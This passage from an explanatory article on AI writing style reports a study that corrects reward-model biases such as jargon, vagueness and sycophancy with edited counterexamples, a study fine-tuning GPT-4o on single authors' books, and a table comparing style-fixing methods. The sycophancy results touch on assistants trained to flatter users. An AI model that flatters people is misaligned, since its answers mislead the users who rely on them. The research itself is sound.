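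To measure a bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by replacing everyday words with medical terms. They then compared four reward models' preferences with those of people, who judged 100 pairs for each bias. They tested LLM judges in the same way. Across the five biases, the models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases.

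The bias may begin as a slight preference in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

The correction uses edited counterexamples:

1. Take a preference pair in which neither answer shows the bias.
2. Have GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected answer.
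3. Train the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to this edited one.

With 500 to 1,000 counterexamples for each bias, the average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of such models, hardly changed. The effect varied greatly between biases:

| Bias | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
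| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored sycophantic answers slightly less, so there was no excess preference to remove. A developer should therefore measure human preferences first and correct only for the features the reward model overvalues.

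The same method could apply to contrast by negation. A developer would add needless contrasts to rejected answers. They would also need pairs in which the preferred answer contains a useful contrast, or the reward model would learn to penalise all contrasts.

It is also unclear how much a better reward model would change an assistant's prose, because Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected models.

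### Training on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether a model could write like a chosen author, and did not target any particular pattern. It compared the model's excerpts with those of 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The excerpts were up to 450 words long and imitated well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

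In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers, including 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each copy to write the excerpts from the descriptions.

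The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The study reports odds ratios, which convert to these shares of comparisons won by the AI excerpt:

| Question and readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better writing, expert readers | 27% | 58% |
| Better writing, general readers | 57% | 70% |
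| Closer to the author's style, expert readers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

Pangram's detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The number of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a high detection score and experts' dislike of an excerpt before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards.

These results are strong evidence that stock patterns are not caused by a lack of ability, at least in short literary passages. A modest amount of further training was enough for GPT-4o to write prose that experts preferred to the work of trained writers. The size of the training set made little difference, and one writer whose work was used for training had published only two books. But 20 examples in a prompt were not enough, so users can't easily override the default style.

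The two conditions are not perfectly comparable, because the first combines three models and 50 authors. The researchers also had ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. A low detection rate shows that the prose no longer resembles typical AI writing, but a model trained on one novelist may have replaced its old stock patterns with that novelist's habits. Every prompt described the content in detail, so the study gives little evidence about whether the models could plan a story of their own.

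### Who can use each method

| Method | Who can use it | Cost | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Anyone | A few words per prompt | The model ignores it or switches to another form |
| Best of six drafts | Anyone with a way to score drafts | Six times the generation | The score favours a worse draft |
| Rewriting | Anyone | At least one extra pass | Patterns remain, or content disappears |
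| Phrase banning during generation | People who run the model themselves | Much slower output with long lists | It blocks phrases the text needs |
| Adapter | People with the model's weights | Hundreds of examples and one graphics processor | It removes too much, or needs a setting for each genre |
| Training on one author | People with fine-tuning access and the books | $81 per author (median), including generation | It narrows the style to one author and raises copyright questions |
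| Corrected reward model | Developers | Up to 1,000 edited pairs per bias, then retraining | It overcorrects |
| Removal of a faulty reward, as with OpenAI's goblins | Developers | An investigation and a new training run | Other causes remain |

A chatbot user can try a specific instruction first, since it takes almost no effort and is easy to undo. A publisher that produces thousands of texts in one genre has more reason to pay for an adapter, because the same setting works for all of them. The developers' methods are the most expensive to try, but they also help people who would never think to write an instruction.

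The published figures can't be used to rank these methods by effectiveness. Even within Boggia's experiments, the untreated rate for speeches varied between tests, from 22.5 in the test of drafts to 39.6 in the test of the instruction and 64.5 in the test of adapter strengths. A fair ranking would require applying every method to one model with the same prompts, counting all the forms of contrast, and asking readers to compare the results without knowing which method produced them.
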